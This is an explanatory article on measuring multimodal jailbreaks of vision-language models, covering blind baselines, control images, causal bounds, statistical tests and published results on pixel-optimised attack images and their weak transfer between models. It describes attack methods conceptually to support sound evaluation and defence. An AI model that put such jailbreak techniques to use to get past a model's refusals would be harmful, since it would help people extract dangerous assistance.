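# Blind baselines: testing whether the image causes a multimodal jailbreak

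## Multimodal jailbreaks and the question a blind baseline asks

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. A multimodal jailbreak is an input combining text and an image that gets such a model to help with a request it should refuse. Researchers usually report how often such an attack works, but this rate doesn't separate the effect of the image from the effect of the text. A blind baseline reruns the attack so that the model cannot see the image that supposedly causes the jailbreak. If the attack still succeeds about as often, it did not need that image.

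### From pixels to tokens

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that it represents as vectors, so an image must also be turned into vectors before the model can use it. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on VLMs, describes the usual design as a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that lets the language model use the encoder's output. The common type of encoder cuts the image into small squares, for instance 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each square into a vector. A transformer, the kind of neural network that also underlies language models, then revises each vector using the others, so that it represents its own square and some of the surroundings. These vectors are the visual tokens. According to *LRCP* (2026), a paper on making VLMs more efficient, most current models also have a projector, which maps the encoder's output into the language model's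 vector space. The visual and text tokens then enter the language model as one sequence.

*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, converts an image into tokens. The model divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches. It then averages neighbouring patches to reduce the grid to 16 by 16, and the resulting 256 visual tokens go into the prompt.

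The model writes its answer one token at a time. With V for the visual tokens, T for the text tokens and y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the answer Y, the probability of a whole answer is a product:

p(Y | V, T) = ∏ⱼ p(yⱼ | V, T, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)

Every factor contains both V and T, so both the picture and the wording can affect the first word, where a refusal often begins. A white canvas differs from no image because in Gemma 3 it takes up the same 256 positions as a photograph, whereas a prompt without an image has no V.

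### Refusal, and ways around it

A language model trained only to continue text has no particular tendency to decline requests, so developers add one later. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) list the common methods: instruction tuning, which trains the model on requests paired with good responses; reinforcement learning from human feedback and other preference methods, which favour responses that raters preferred; and safeguards placed in the prompt. The model learns from examples to decline some requests and answer others, and what it has learned can fail on inputs unlike those examples.

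Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MMJailBench*, cite two explanations that earlier work gave for such failures in text models. The first is competing objectives, where training to follow instructions conflicts with training to refuse. The second is mismatched generalisation, where the model can understand kinds of input that its safety training didn't cover. Images are an obvious candidate for the second explanation if most of the refusal examples were plain text.

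Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft formally define a jailbreak in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026). The attacker starts from a harmful request and transforms it, or changes the system's settings, to get the system to comply. The transformation can also leave the request unchanged. Without an image, this special case is the bare request, which is the harmful request in plain words. For multimodal jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues write the attack as a mapping from a harmful request q to a pair (I, t), where I is the attack image and t is the accompanying attack text.

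*A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists, with sources, three kinds of image that the literature credits with helping a jailbreak. An optimised image has pixels that the attacker has adjusted by computation until the model tends to comply. A typographic image shows the harmful request as written text, so that the prompt itself can stay innocuous. A query-relevant image shows a scene related to the request, such as an object or activity it concerns.

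### Counting successes

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which the judge labels the model's response as real help. The judge, a model or a person, labels each response as a refusal, an answer or a harmful answer. In Chouldechova and colleagues' definition, the judge assesses the response against the original request, even if the attack disguised that request. The judge can therefore apply the same criterion to the full attack, the attack text alone and the bare request.

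Studies set different thresholds for a successful jailbreak, so a half-helpful answer could easily count as a success in one study and a failure in another. Chen and colleagues use the rubric of StrongREJECT, a benchmark that Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024) introduced in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. A judge model gives refusals a zero and rates every other response from 1 to 5 on how specific it is and from 1 to 5 on how convincing it is. The score is the mean of the two ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 counts as a success, so a response with a 3 on both scales passes. Wang and colleagues have OpenAI's GPT-5 rate harmfulness from 1 to 5 and count only a 4 or a 5 as a success, which excludes safety warnings and high-level discussion.

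The refusal rate is the share of requests the model declines. Zhang and colleagues count indirect refusals as well as direct ones. The ASR can be lower than 100% minus the refusal rate, because some answers are useless. Suppose a model declines 60 of 100 harmful requests, gives real help with 25 and produces vague or broken text for the other 15. Its refusal rate is 60% and its ASR is 25%. Souly and colleagues found that earlier scoring methods considerably overstated success compared with human judgement, and that jailbreaks that got past a model's safety training also tended to make it less capable. An image might therefore lower the refusal rate without changing the ASR.

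Judges also make mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automatic judges with 6,642 human labels on responses to text attacks and found them, on average, only slightly better than chance. The human labellers saw only responses that one automatic judge had marked as harmful, so the result describes contested cases better than responses in general. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) similarly concludes that a reported ASR can depend more on the judge than on the attack. Using the same judge with and without the image removes only part of this problem, because an attack can change the style of the responses and therefore the judge's error rate.

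The number of attempts also matters. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes an ASR that averages over N attempts from one that counts a request as jailbroken if any of the N attempts succeeds. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts have about a 65% chance of at least one success. An attack with ten attempts would therefore look far stronger than a blind baseline with one, even if the image had no effect. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this kind of mistake to comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another.

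### What a high rate leaves open

Suppose the bare request succeeds 5% of the time and the full attack 70%. The 65-point increase is the combined effect of the pair (I, t), and these two rates aren't enough to tell how much the image contributed. If the attack text wraps the request in a story or a professional pretext, it might reach 68% without the image, in which case the image added two points. If the attack text alone stays at 5%, the success depends on adding the image, though it may still take both, for instance if the text contains instructions for using what the image shows.

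Many published evaluations have this gap. Wang and colleagues observe that existing benchmarks typically build one fixed prompt-image pair for each harmful task, so the harmful aim, the prompt's framing, the picture's content and the way the instruction reaches the model are not varied separately. Chen and colleagues make the same criticism of HADES, an attack that embeds harmful content in an image and amplifies it. They note that the original study linked the image to the attack's success, but the attack also changed the text request.

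A blind baseline provides the missing comparison by keeping the text and removing the attack image. The experimenter can omit the image, blank it, replace it with another or use the original from before optimisation, but these options do not all test the same thing. In a typographic attack, if the harmful request appears only in the image, removing the image also removes the request, which makes a low blind ASR almost inevitable.

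### Blind baselines in other fields

Researchers on visual question answering, the task of answering a written question about a picture, ran into this problem a decade earlier. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) introduced a large dataset for the task and also tested models trained on the questions alone. The best of these scored 50.39%, against 57.75% for the best model with the image. On another dataset, *Ask Your Neurons* (2015) reported 17.15% without images and 19.43% with them. Models could answer *VQA* questions without the image partly because people wrote them while looking at the pictures and tended to ask about things that were there. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) calculated that answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scored 87%, and rebuilt the dataset so that most questions came with two similar images and two different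 answers. The problem persists in recent benchmarks. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) discarded 40.7% of the items in 18 widely used benchmarks because models could answer them from the text. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models still scored 49 to 60% with the image withheld, or replaced with a plain grey one for models that cannot run without an image. Newer tests can be harder to pass without the image. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed only 4 of 522 tasks on all three attempts when the pictures and other media were removed.

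Natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), has its own blind baseline. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a classifier that never saw the premise. It reached 69.00% on the best-known dataset, about twice the score from always choosing the most common label, because certain words in the hypotheses were clues to the label. The baseline is still in use, for example in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026). Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, brought the idea to security research. A membership inference attack tries to tell whether a given text was in a model's training data, and their blind version never consulted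 the model. On the WikiMIA dataset, it identified 94.7% of the training texts at a 5% false-positive rate, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack. The training texts came from Wikipedia pages on events before 2017 and the others from pages on events after the start of 2023, so the vocabulary was enough to separate them. Blind methods also beat the best reported attack on the other seven datasets they tried.

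A high blind score on questions about a picture means that the questions are a poor test of vision. With jailbreaks, it shows that the attack text is dangerous by itself. The attack is still a jailbreak, so the score undermines only the claim that the picture was responsible. Jailbreaks also have no fixed chance level, unlike multiple-choice questions, so the ASR of the bare request has to serve as the floor.

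### Where a defence should act

Defences assume different causes. Chen and colleagues point out that filters for visually dense pictures, checks on whether image and text agree in meaning, and changes to the stage where the model combines the two all have different targets. The survey *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026) sorts defences by whether they inspect the input, control or review the output, or retrain the model.

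If the text causes the jailbreak, screening images will not help, because the attacker can drop the picture. Language models without vision may well have the same weakness, so the remedy is refusal training on that kind of wording or a filter that detects it. If the image causes the jailbreak, a text filter may find only a harmless sentence, and the defence has to act on the image or on the visual tokens made from it. Even an image filter can miss the attack, since a blank image, as Zhang and colleagues note, contains no harmful content to flag. If the jailbreak needs both text and image, they may each pass a separate filter, and only a check that processes them together might catch the attack. Reviewing the model's answer before the user sees it does not require knowing the cause, but it relies on automatic classification of harmful answers, the same task on which the judges make mistakes.

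## What each control condition holds fixed

An effect is a difference between two conditions, so its size depends on what the experimenter compares the attack with. Höfler (2005), in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, gives the example of drug trials. A trial against a placebo excludes the benefit patients get from believing they are being treated, while a trial against an established drug measures only how much better the new drug is. "The effect of the image" is similarly ambiguous until the experimenter specifies what replaces it.

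### Seven controls

The bare request keeps only the harmful goal and drops both the attack text and the image. It can show that there was no refusal to overcome, because a model that already helps when asked plainly needs no jailbreak. On one published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, models complied with between 31 and 52% of the plain requests. Chouldechova and colleagues inspected the set and concluded that answering many of them, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps, would not break any provider's usage policy. The bare request can't separate the effect of the text from that of the image. Chen and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave real help with 1.3% of bare requests and with 28.4% once they used a composite attack image, and they take this as evidence that the image contributes. But every attack image in their setup comes with a text wrapper that the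 bare request lacks, so the wrapper could account for some of the 27-point increase.

Sending the attack text without the image keeps the wording fixed and removes everything visual. If the attack still succeeds, it doesn't need the image. If the ASR falls, the loss of visual content may not be the cause, because removing the image also shortens the prompt and may leave the text referring to something that isn't there. A model told to follow instructions in a missing image may ask for the image, which the judge will count as a failed attack. The change in length can also be large. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the image input took up between 194 and 4,160 tokens, depending on the model and on the size and number of images. To test whether length alone mattered, they also replaced the image with neutral filler text of the same token count.

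A blank image keeps the prompt's wording and the presence of an image the same. If it has the same dimensions as the attack image, it also keeps the number of visual tokens the same, so only the picture's content differs. If the blank image works as well as the attack image, the picture's content did not cause the jailbreak. The blank image should also go in the same place in the prompt. The language models that Zhang and colleagues tested process the prompt from left to right, so an image can change how the model represents the request only if it comes before the request. They also found that a blank image changes how readily most of these models refuse, so it is not a neutral substitute for no image.

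A noise image of random pixels gives the model a visually busy input without any recognisable object. If it works as well as the attack image, the meaning of the picture can't explain the success. If noise works and a blank image doesn't, visual complexity or unfamiliarity might be responsible. Failures are harder to interpret, because a noise image can trigger safeguards outside the model. Chen and colleagues measured an ASR of zero when they sent Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 composite images partly filled with noise, but this result isn't evidence of how Claude itself responds to noise. They found in their logs that the provider's interface had returned an empty response or an error for all 313 requests, compared with about 4% when unrelated photographs replaced the noise.

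The unrelated-photograph control keeps the text the same and still gives the model a natural picture, but the picture's subject has nothing to do with the request. It can refute the claim that the picture has to be relevant. Any one photograph may have peculiarities, so Zhang and colleagues used a single fixed photograph in one condition and rotated through twenty everyday photographs in another. Chen and colleagues also ran a stricter version, in which they gave each request a scene generated for a different request. The matched and mismatched conditions then contain the same scenes, and only the pairing differs. Since the mismatched scenes still come from harmful topics, the comparison does not show whether a harmless picture would have worked.

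The starting image is a control only for optimised attacks. It has the same subject and dimensions as the attack image, without the computed pixel changes. If the attack works equally well with the starting image, the optimisation added nothing. The picture itself may still have helped, so the experimenter also needs a condition with a blank image or no image.

The matched text version keeps the image's information but presents it as text, using a written description or, for a typographic attack, the words the image displays. If this version succeeds as often as the original, the attack does not depend on a weakness specific to vision, even though the information in the image may have been essential. An attack can therefore fail with a blank image and still succeed as text. A description never matches a photograph exactly. For example, it may state outright what the photograph only suggested,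 and so make a refusal more likely.

### Presence and content effects

With the attack text fixed, a blank image splits the effect of the attack image into two parts:

presence effect = ASR(blank image) − ASR(no image)

content effect = ASR(attack image) − ASR(blank image)

When the two are added, ASR(blank image) cancels out. What remains is ASR(attack image) − ASR(no image), the total image effect.

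The presence and content effects can have opposite signs. In an invented example, the attack text succeeds 40% of the time without an image, 33% with a blank image and 45% with the attack image. The presence effect is −7 points, the content effect is +12 and the total is +5. An experimenter who only removed the image would conclude that it hardly mattered, and would miss the 12-point effect of its content. If the blank image had also reached 45%, the total would still be +5, but all of it would come from the presence effect.

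Zhang and colleagues recommend comparing any attack that adds an image against a blank-image baseline before crediting the gain to the image's content. Few studies report all the rates this comparison requires, though Wang and colleagues do in MMJailBench.

The size of the content effect depends on the control image. Replacing the blank with noise or an unrelated photograph would change how the same total effect is split between presence and content, so a content effect measured against noise in one study isn't comparable with one measured against a white canvas in another. The presence effect covers everything that comes with attaching an image, including the longer prompt. Isolating the effect of length requires another condition, such as the filler text.

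### Crossing the text with the image

Two texts and two image conditions make four combinations. The rates in this table are invented:

| | No image | Attack image |
|---|---|---|
| Bare request | 2% | 3% |
| Attack text | 40% | 45% |

The full attack succeeds 45% of the time, the attack text without the image 40%, and the bare request 2%. The image's effect is the 5-point difference between the first two conditions, because both include the same attack text. The difference between the full attack and the bare request is 43 points, but 38 of those come from the attack text alone.

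The image adds 5 points to the attack text's success rate but only 1 point to the bare request's, so its effect depends on the wording around it. This is called an interaction. If the separate effects simply added up, the full attack would succeed 2 + 38 + 1 = 41% of the time. It succeeds 45% of the time, so the interaction is 4 points. Höfler calls such a joint effect superadditive and explains that the two factors must then act together in at least some cases. Here, at least 4 in 100 requests needed both the attack text and the image, provided that neither ever turns a success into a failure. An interaction of zero wouldn't show that no request needed both, because requests that succeed with either one alone could cancel them out in the totals.

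In an extreme case, the bare request, the attack text alone and the bare request with the image all score 0%, and the full attack scores 60%. Removing either the image or the attack text then lowers the score by 60 points. These drops can't be treated as separate contributions to the full attack's score, because they add up to 120 points.

There is no unique way to divide the 60 points between the image and the text. An even split of 30 each is a convention, and another experimenter could defend a different one. In the counterfactual account that Höfler describes, a cause is a factor without which the outcome would not have occurred, and one outcome can have several causes. It is therefore correct to say that the jailbreak needed both the image and the text, but the claim that half of it came from the image has no meaning in this account.

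The milder example has a similar ambiguity. Of the 43 points, the image accounts for 1 if it is added to the bare request before the text, and 5 if it is added after. The 5-point figure is the right one for judging whether this attack, with this wording, gains from its image, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the image is in general.

### How many successes needed the image

Suppose an attack succeeds on 35 of 100 requests without its image and on 45 with it. It is tempting to divide 35 by 45 and say that 78% of the successes would have happened anyway. This assumes that all 35 requests that succeeded without the image also succeeded with it, which the totals can't confirm. The two groups of successes might overlap completely or not at all:

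| Outcome for the request | Greatest overlap | No overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with and without the image | 35 | 0 |
| Succeeds only with the image | 10 | 45 |
| Succeeds only without the image | 0 | 35 |
| Fails both ways | 55 | 20 |

Both columns add up to the same totals. Between 0 and 35 requests can succeed both with and without the image, so 78% is only an upper bound on the share of successes that would have happened without it. The number of successes that needed the image is between 10 and 45.

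Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived the general form of these limits. Let A be the success rate with the cause present and N the rate without it. They define the probability of necessity and sufficiency, PNS, as the chance that a case has the outcome with the cause and would not have it without. When experimental rates are all that is known,

max(0, A − N) ≤ PNS ≤ min(A, 1 − N)

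With A = 0.45 and N = 0.35, PNS is between 0.10 and 0.45. Dividing by A gives the share of successful attacks that needed the image, between 22% and 100%. These limits are sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow them without further assumptions or data. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses partial knowledge of the causal structure to tighten them.

If we assume the image never makes an otherwise successful request fail, the range for PNS narrows to a single value, A − N, or 10 requests in 100. Epidemiologists call this assumption "no prevention". It is risky here because some models refuse more often when a prompt includes an image, and an attack image could well cause some refusals while overcoming others.

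Even without the assumption, most of the successes needed the image if the ASR with the image is more than twice the ASR without it, because the lower limit on the share that needed it is then above one half. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used a similar criterion, a doubling of risk, for legal responsibility. The criterion is conservative, because most of the successes may have needed the image even when the ASR did not double.

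### Paired results

An experimenter can replace these limits with exact counts by running every request in both conditions and recording each pair of outcomes. In one test by Zhang and colleagues on 100 harmless requests, the model Qwen3-VL-8B refused 46 without an image and 82 with a blank one. From these totals alone, the number refused in both conditions could be anywhere from 28 to 46. The paired results show that it was 45. Of the 38 requests whose outcome changed, the model refused 37 only with the image and one only without it.

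The counts are less conclusive if the model's answers vary from run to run. If a request has a 50% chance of success in either condition, it will succeed with the image and fail without it a quarter of the time, even if the image has no effect. Chen and colleagues ran Google's Gemma 3 4B three times on identical inputs and estimated that two runs would receive different verdicts for about 10 to 12% of requests. They therefore averaged three runs per request in their main comparisons. Always choosing the most probable next token removes most of this variation, though Zhang and colleagues found that repeated runs still differed slightly.

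McNemar's test is a standard way to check whether the changes could be due to chance. It uses only the requests whose outcome differs between the two conditions. If the image has no effect, each change is equally likely to go either way. In the earlier example, 45 requests succeed with the image and 35 without it. If 10 requests succeed only with the image and none succeed only without it, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 0.2% of the time. If 30 succeed only with the image and 20 only without it, the totals are the same but the probability is about 20%. By the usual 5% standard, only the 10–0 split is statistically significant.

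A non-significant result does not prove that the image has no effect, because the experiment may have been too small. For one set of paired tests on 313 requests, Chen and colleagues calculated that the smallest effect they had an 80% chance of detecting was about 6 to 10 points, depending on the comparison. The tests could easily have missed the 5-point effect in the two-by-two example. They estimate that reliably detecting a 6-point effect would take 830 requests. In one comparison on a smaller set of 119 requests, the threshold was 13 points and the observed difference was 6. They described that test as underpowered instead of concluding that there was no effect.

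Researchers can claim that the image has no effect only if the confidence interval is narrow enough to exclude any effect that would matter. If the estimated image effect is 1 point with a 95% interval from −2 to +4, a large effect is unlikely. The same estimate with an interval from −9 to +11 does not rule one out. Testing many images on many models can also produce false positives, since about one in twenty comparisons without a real effect will look significant at the 5% level. Researchers can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each test.

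Pairing doesn't remove errors by the judge. As Chouldechova and colleagues show, the measured ASR depends on how often the judge recognises a real success and how often it mistakes a failure for one:

measured ASR = (true-positive rate × true ASR) + (false-positive rate × (1 − true ASR))

In their example, two models both have a true ASR of 50%, and a judge is 80% accurate on each. The judge reports 60% for one and 46% for the other because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each. If the same errors occurred in two conditions on one model, the image would appear to have a 14-point effect when it had none. Checking a sample of verdicts by hand in each condition would reveal this problem, but a single accuracy figure for the judge would not.

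### Floors, ceilings and repeated attempts

If the attack text alone succeeds 97% of the time, adding an image can raise the success rate by at most 3 points. A small difference near this ceiling is weak evidence that the image has no effect. Zhang and colleagues found a similar ceiling on refusals when Qwen3-VL-8B refused 97 of 100 harmful requests both with and without a blank image. They left the harmful requests out of a test of whether an intervention inside the model could increase refusals, because the refusal rate could hardly rise.

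A floor effect also makes conditions hard to compare. Chen and colleagues tested four versions of a typographic attack on GPT-4o, and all four had an ASR of zero. The judge's highest score for the original version was 0.011, far below the 0.5 that counts as a success. These results show that GPT-4o resisted all four versions, but not whether some are more effective than others on a model that sometimes complies.

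Ceilings can also distort interactions. Suppose the bare request scores 2%, and adding either the attack text or the image raises this to 70%. Adding the two effects predicts 138% for the full attack, so even a score of 100% would make the text and image appear to interfere with each other. Researchers can avoid this by choosing models and requests with rates in the middle of the scale. Studies of refusal can also include harmless requests that sound risky. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested refused between 3.5% and 87.4% of these requests when there was no image, which left room to see a change in either direction.

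Giving an attack more attempts than its control can severely inflate the attack's measured advantage. Chouldechova and colleagues submitted bare requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older text model, 50 times each at a setting that makes its answers more random. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. The study that compiled those requests reported success rates of 31% for a single bare attempt and 88% for its best jailbreak with about 50 attempts. The two studies' judges were not identical, but repetition could account for most of the jailbreak's apparent advantage over a single bare request.

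Giving both conditions the same number of attempts makes the comparison fair, but the number chosen still affects the size of the difference. If each attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. If p is 40% without the image and 45% with it for every request, the success rates after ten attempts are 99.4% and 99.7%. The 5-point difference has shrunk to less than half a point because both rates are close to 100%. When p is low, more attempts can widen the difference instead. If p is 1% without the image and 3% with it, the rates after twenty attempts are 18% and 46%, so a 2-point difference has grown to about 27 points.

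Medicine has a related problem with timing. According to *Causal models in epidemiology*, the usual estimates of the share of a disease that an exposure causes are generally too low, by an unknown amount, mainly because they can't account for cases that would have occurred eventually but happened sooner because of the exposure. An attack image may likewise produce on the first attempt a success that the text alone would have reached on the seventh. Counting the requests that succeed within ten attempts hides this difference, but the success rate per attempt or the number of attempts before the first success would show it.

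## Optimised images compared with the unaltered picture

The closest control for an optimised image is the starting image, which lacks only the computed pixel changes. The attacker chooses those changes by using the model's weights to compute how each pixel affects the probability of a compliant answer. Many studies cap the change at a value called ε. With ε = 8/255, no colour value may move by more than 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, a change that is hard to see. Without a cap, the result may look nothing like the starting image.

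### Results on the model under attack

Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Image Hijacks*, attacked a version of the open VLM LLaVA built on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. They tested each image on 100 harmful requests not used in the optimisation and judged the answers by hand. As a sanity check, they also tested an unmodified photograph of the Eiffel Tower.

| Largest change to any colour value | ASR |
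|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 4% |
| 1/255 | 10% |
| 2/255 | 8% |
| 4/255 | 76% |
| 8/255 | 92% |
| 16/255 | 92% |
| 32/255 | 90% |
| No limit | 64% |

The original photograph's 4% ASR probably reflects the model more than the picture. Bailey and colleagues suggest that training Llama 2 to handle images undid some of its safety training. With pixel changes of up to 8/255, the ASR rises by 88 points to 92%, so by Tian and Pearl's lower bound, at least 88 of the 92 successes needed those changes. The 10% ASR at 1/255 is much weaker evidence that the pixel changes matter, because McNemar's test would give a p-value between about 0.03 and 0.18, depending on how many of the four prompts that succeeded with the original photograph also succeeded at 1/255.

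The ASR fell to 64% when there was no limit on how much the pixels could change. In the failed answers, the model produced the opening words of a compliant answer but then did not answer the request. Bailey and colleagues suspected that the optimisation had overfitted to those opening words, which were its target.

They also optimised a string of 32 text tokens, the same number they report for an image in LLaVA, and left the image input empty. This text reached 82%, more than the image at 4/255 and less than the image at 8/255. Because this test adds new attack text, it isn't a blind baseline for the image attack. It shows that the model's refusals can also fail without an image, but the pixel changes still had an 88-point effect.

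An earlier study found much higher rates with an unaltered picture. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, paired a photograph of a panda with 40 harmful instructions and sampled ten answers to each from MiniGPT-4, another open VLM. They repeated the test with optimised images and with optimised text, again judging the answers by hand.

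| Input | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Threats to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered panda | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| Image, ε = 16/255 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Image, ε = 32/255 | 70.0% | 74.4% | 87.3% | 73.3% |
| Image, ε = 64/255 | 77.7% | 84.4% | 81.3% | 53.3% |
| Image, no limit | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |
| Optimised text | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% |

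The unaltered panda in the first row already reached 48.9% for disinformation, so the pixel changes added 10 points to reach 58.9%. Without that baseline, 58.9% would look like a strong result. At the same ε, they added 35 points for identity attacks. With only 40 instructions across four categories, some of the unevenness between rows may be due to chance.

Qi and colleagues optimised the images only to make derogatory sentences more probable, yet the model's help with violence and crime rose by about 30 points or more. The images therefore did more than make the model repeat the sentences used in the optimisation.

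Two of the comparisons are inexact. The images with no limit started from random noise rather than the panda. The optimised text replaced the image, so its low score on violence and crime reflects both the new text and the removal of the panda.

Later measurements cover more models and more starting pictures. *Steering Away from Harm* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2024) tests a defence but also reports results for undefended models, using photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. On MiniGPT-4, the ASR was 24.6% with the unaltered photographs and between 44.6% and 53.6% with the optimised ones, depending on ε. On Alibaba's Qwen2-VL, it rose from zero to between 67.3% and 76.4%. The supplement to the published version (2025) adds LLaVA-v1.5, where the ASR rose from 13.6% to between 51.8% and 56.4%. Qwen2-VL had the lowest ASR of the three models with unaltered photographs but the highest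 with optimised ones, so a low starting rate does not indicate that a model can resist this kind of attack.

The supplement also shows that a high score can be misleading without a control. In a separate test of toxic language, LLaVA-v1.5 scored between 83.7% and 85.5% with optimised images and 75.0% with unaltered ones, so the optimisation added only about 10 points.

### Random changes of the same size

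The starting image leaves one alternative explanation open. An optimised image is a disturbed photograph, and disturbance of any kind might weaken refusals, for instance by making the input unlike anything in the safety training. To test this, an experimenter can apply random pixel changes of the same size to the starting image. The effect of the pixel changes then divides into two parts:

effect of disturbance = ASR(randomly changed image) − ASR(starting image)

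effect of the computed pattern = ASR(optimised image) − ASR(randomly changed image)

If the random changes worked as well as the optimised ones, the optimisation would have contributed nothing, even though the attack image was more effective than the starting image.

Random noise can have the same limit ε as the optimised changes but be smaller on average. Random values spread evenly between −ε and +ε have an average size of ε/2, while an optimiser may push many pixels to the limit. Shuffling the optimised changes among the pixels is a fairer control, because it keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement.

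The main results of Bailey and colleagues, Qi and colleagues, and Wang, Wang and Zhang compare optimised images with unaltered ones, but not with randomly altered ones. Bailey and colleagues did add random noise to finished attack images, to test whether it would stop the attacks from working.

Qi and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and then uses an image-generating model to reconstruct a clean version. They measured how often MiniGPT-4 continued a set of provocative text prompts with toxic language. The rate was 34.8% with the unaltered panda and 66.0% with the image optimised without a limit. After DiffPure, the rate for the optimised image fell to between 31.0% and 33.8%, depending on the amount of noise, so the effect depended on details that the reconstruction removed. For the image with ε = 16/255, however, the rate fell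 only from 53.6% to near 50% at two of the three noise levels. DiffPure also alters the rest of the picture, so it can't fully replace a random-change control.

### Trying the image on other models

An attacker without access to a model's weights might optimise an image on an open model and use it on a closed one. Testing whether the image works on the closed model matters for security and shows how widely the claim that the image causes the jailbreak applies.

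Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, ran the largest test of this kind, on more than 40 open VLMs, including 18 they had built themselves. They optimised each image against one of 30 models, starting from either a photograph or random noise, and used three sets of harmful requests and answers. They compared the initial image with the optimised one on the attacked model and on the others. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rated how harmful and useful each answer was on a scale from 0 to 100%. The percentages below are these ratings, not ASRs.

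The optimised image always jailbroke the model it was made for, but had little or no effect on any other, even one with the same visual encoder or language model. An image optimised against eight models at once jailbroke all eight, but still failed on models outside the group.

Transfer appeared only between near-identical models. When models had the same initial weights and differed only in additional training data, ratings on the new models rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model. Schaeffer and colleagues also attacked a model after one pass through its training data and tried the image on the same model after three passes. The later version scored about 40% with the image and about 30% without an attack, so the image raised the rating by only about 10 percentage points. An image optimised against eight close relatives of a target transferred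 strongly, except when the target had a different sequence of training stages.

These failures are also relevant to the missing random-change control. An optimised image shown to a model it was not made for is still heavily disturbed, but its pattern is not tuned to that model. If disturbance alone weakened refusals, the ratings should have risen on those models too, but they mostly did not.

Niu and colleagues had reported earlier in 2024 that images optimised on versions of MiniGPT-4 also jailbroke four other VLMs. Schaeffer and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the disagreement. Niu and colleagues did not report how often the models refused without the attack, and they counted any answer as a success unless it opened with a stock refusal phrase, so nonsense could count. Their ASR of roughly 25% on LLaVA was about what Schaeffer and colleagues saw from similar models without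 an adversarial image. Niu and colleagues also started from harmful pictures and gave credit for answers that partly described the picture, which could raise the score before any optimisation.

Schaeffer and colleagues then took the published example of successful transfer to LLaVA, sent the same request without an image, and got a nearly identical answer. Some of the other reported successes may have needed the image, but the original figures can't establish this without baseline rates.

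An optimised image's success rate on a new model has to be compared with the starting image's rate on that same model. In Qi and colleagues' transfer tests, an image made for LLaVA produced toxic continuations 44.8% of the time on MiniGPT-4, while one made for MiniGPT-4 produced them 17.9% of the time on LLaVA. Without an attack, the rates were 34.8% on MiniGPT-4 and 9.2% on LLaVA, so the increases were similar, at 10.0 and 8.7 percentage points. Both increases may be too high, because Qi and colleagues reported the strongest of four images for each pair of models.

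### Fusion models

The VLMs discussed so far pass an image through an encoder and a projector. A fusion model instead converts images into discrete tokens, like those of text, and learns from both together from the start. This conversion hinders optimisation because its output changes in jumps, so it provides no gradient to show which way to change a pixel. Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, got round this by replacing the conversion with a smooth approximation.

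They tested 80 harmful requests on Meta's Chameleon-7B. The ASR was 2.5% with no attack, about 70% with images optimised separately for each request, and 63.8% with optimised text. By their estimate, optimising the images took about a third as much computation as optimising the text. They compared the images with no attack, not with the starting photograph, which would have been a closer control. The increase therefore includes any presence effect, though that effect would have to be very large to explain a gap of nearly 70 points.

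More seriously, these rates come from a model with the approximation still in place. When Rando and colleagues restored the normal conversion step, the rate for one version of the attack fell from 71.3% to 47.5%. The rate for the other fell from 70.0% to zero, so its images jailbroke only the modified model.

The optimised images did not transfer here either. On the larger Chameleon-30B, the ASR was zero with and without them. On LLaVA-1.6, it was 8.8% with no attack and 10.0% with the images, a difference of one request in 80. Optimised text raised it to as much as 41.3%.

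### Why the effect stays with one model

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) attribute the contrast between image and text attacks to where each attack acts. Two models can respond similarly to the same words but represent them differently internally. An attack on the words can therefore work on both models, while an image attack fitted to one model's internal vectors has little effect on the other.

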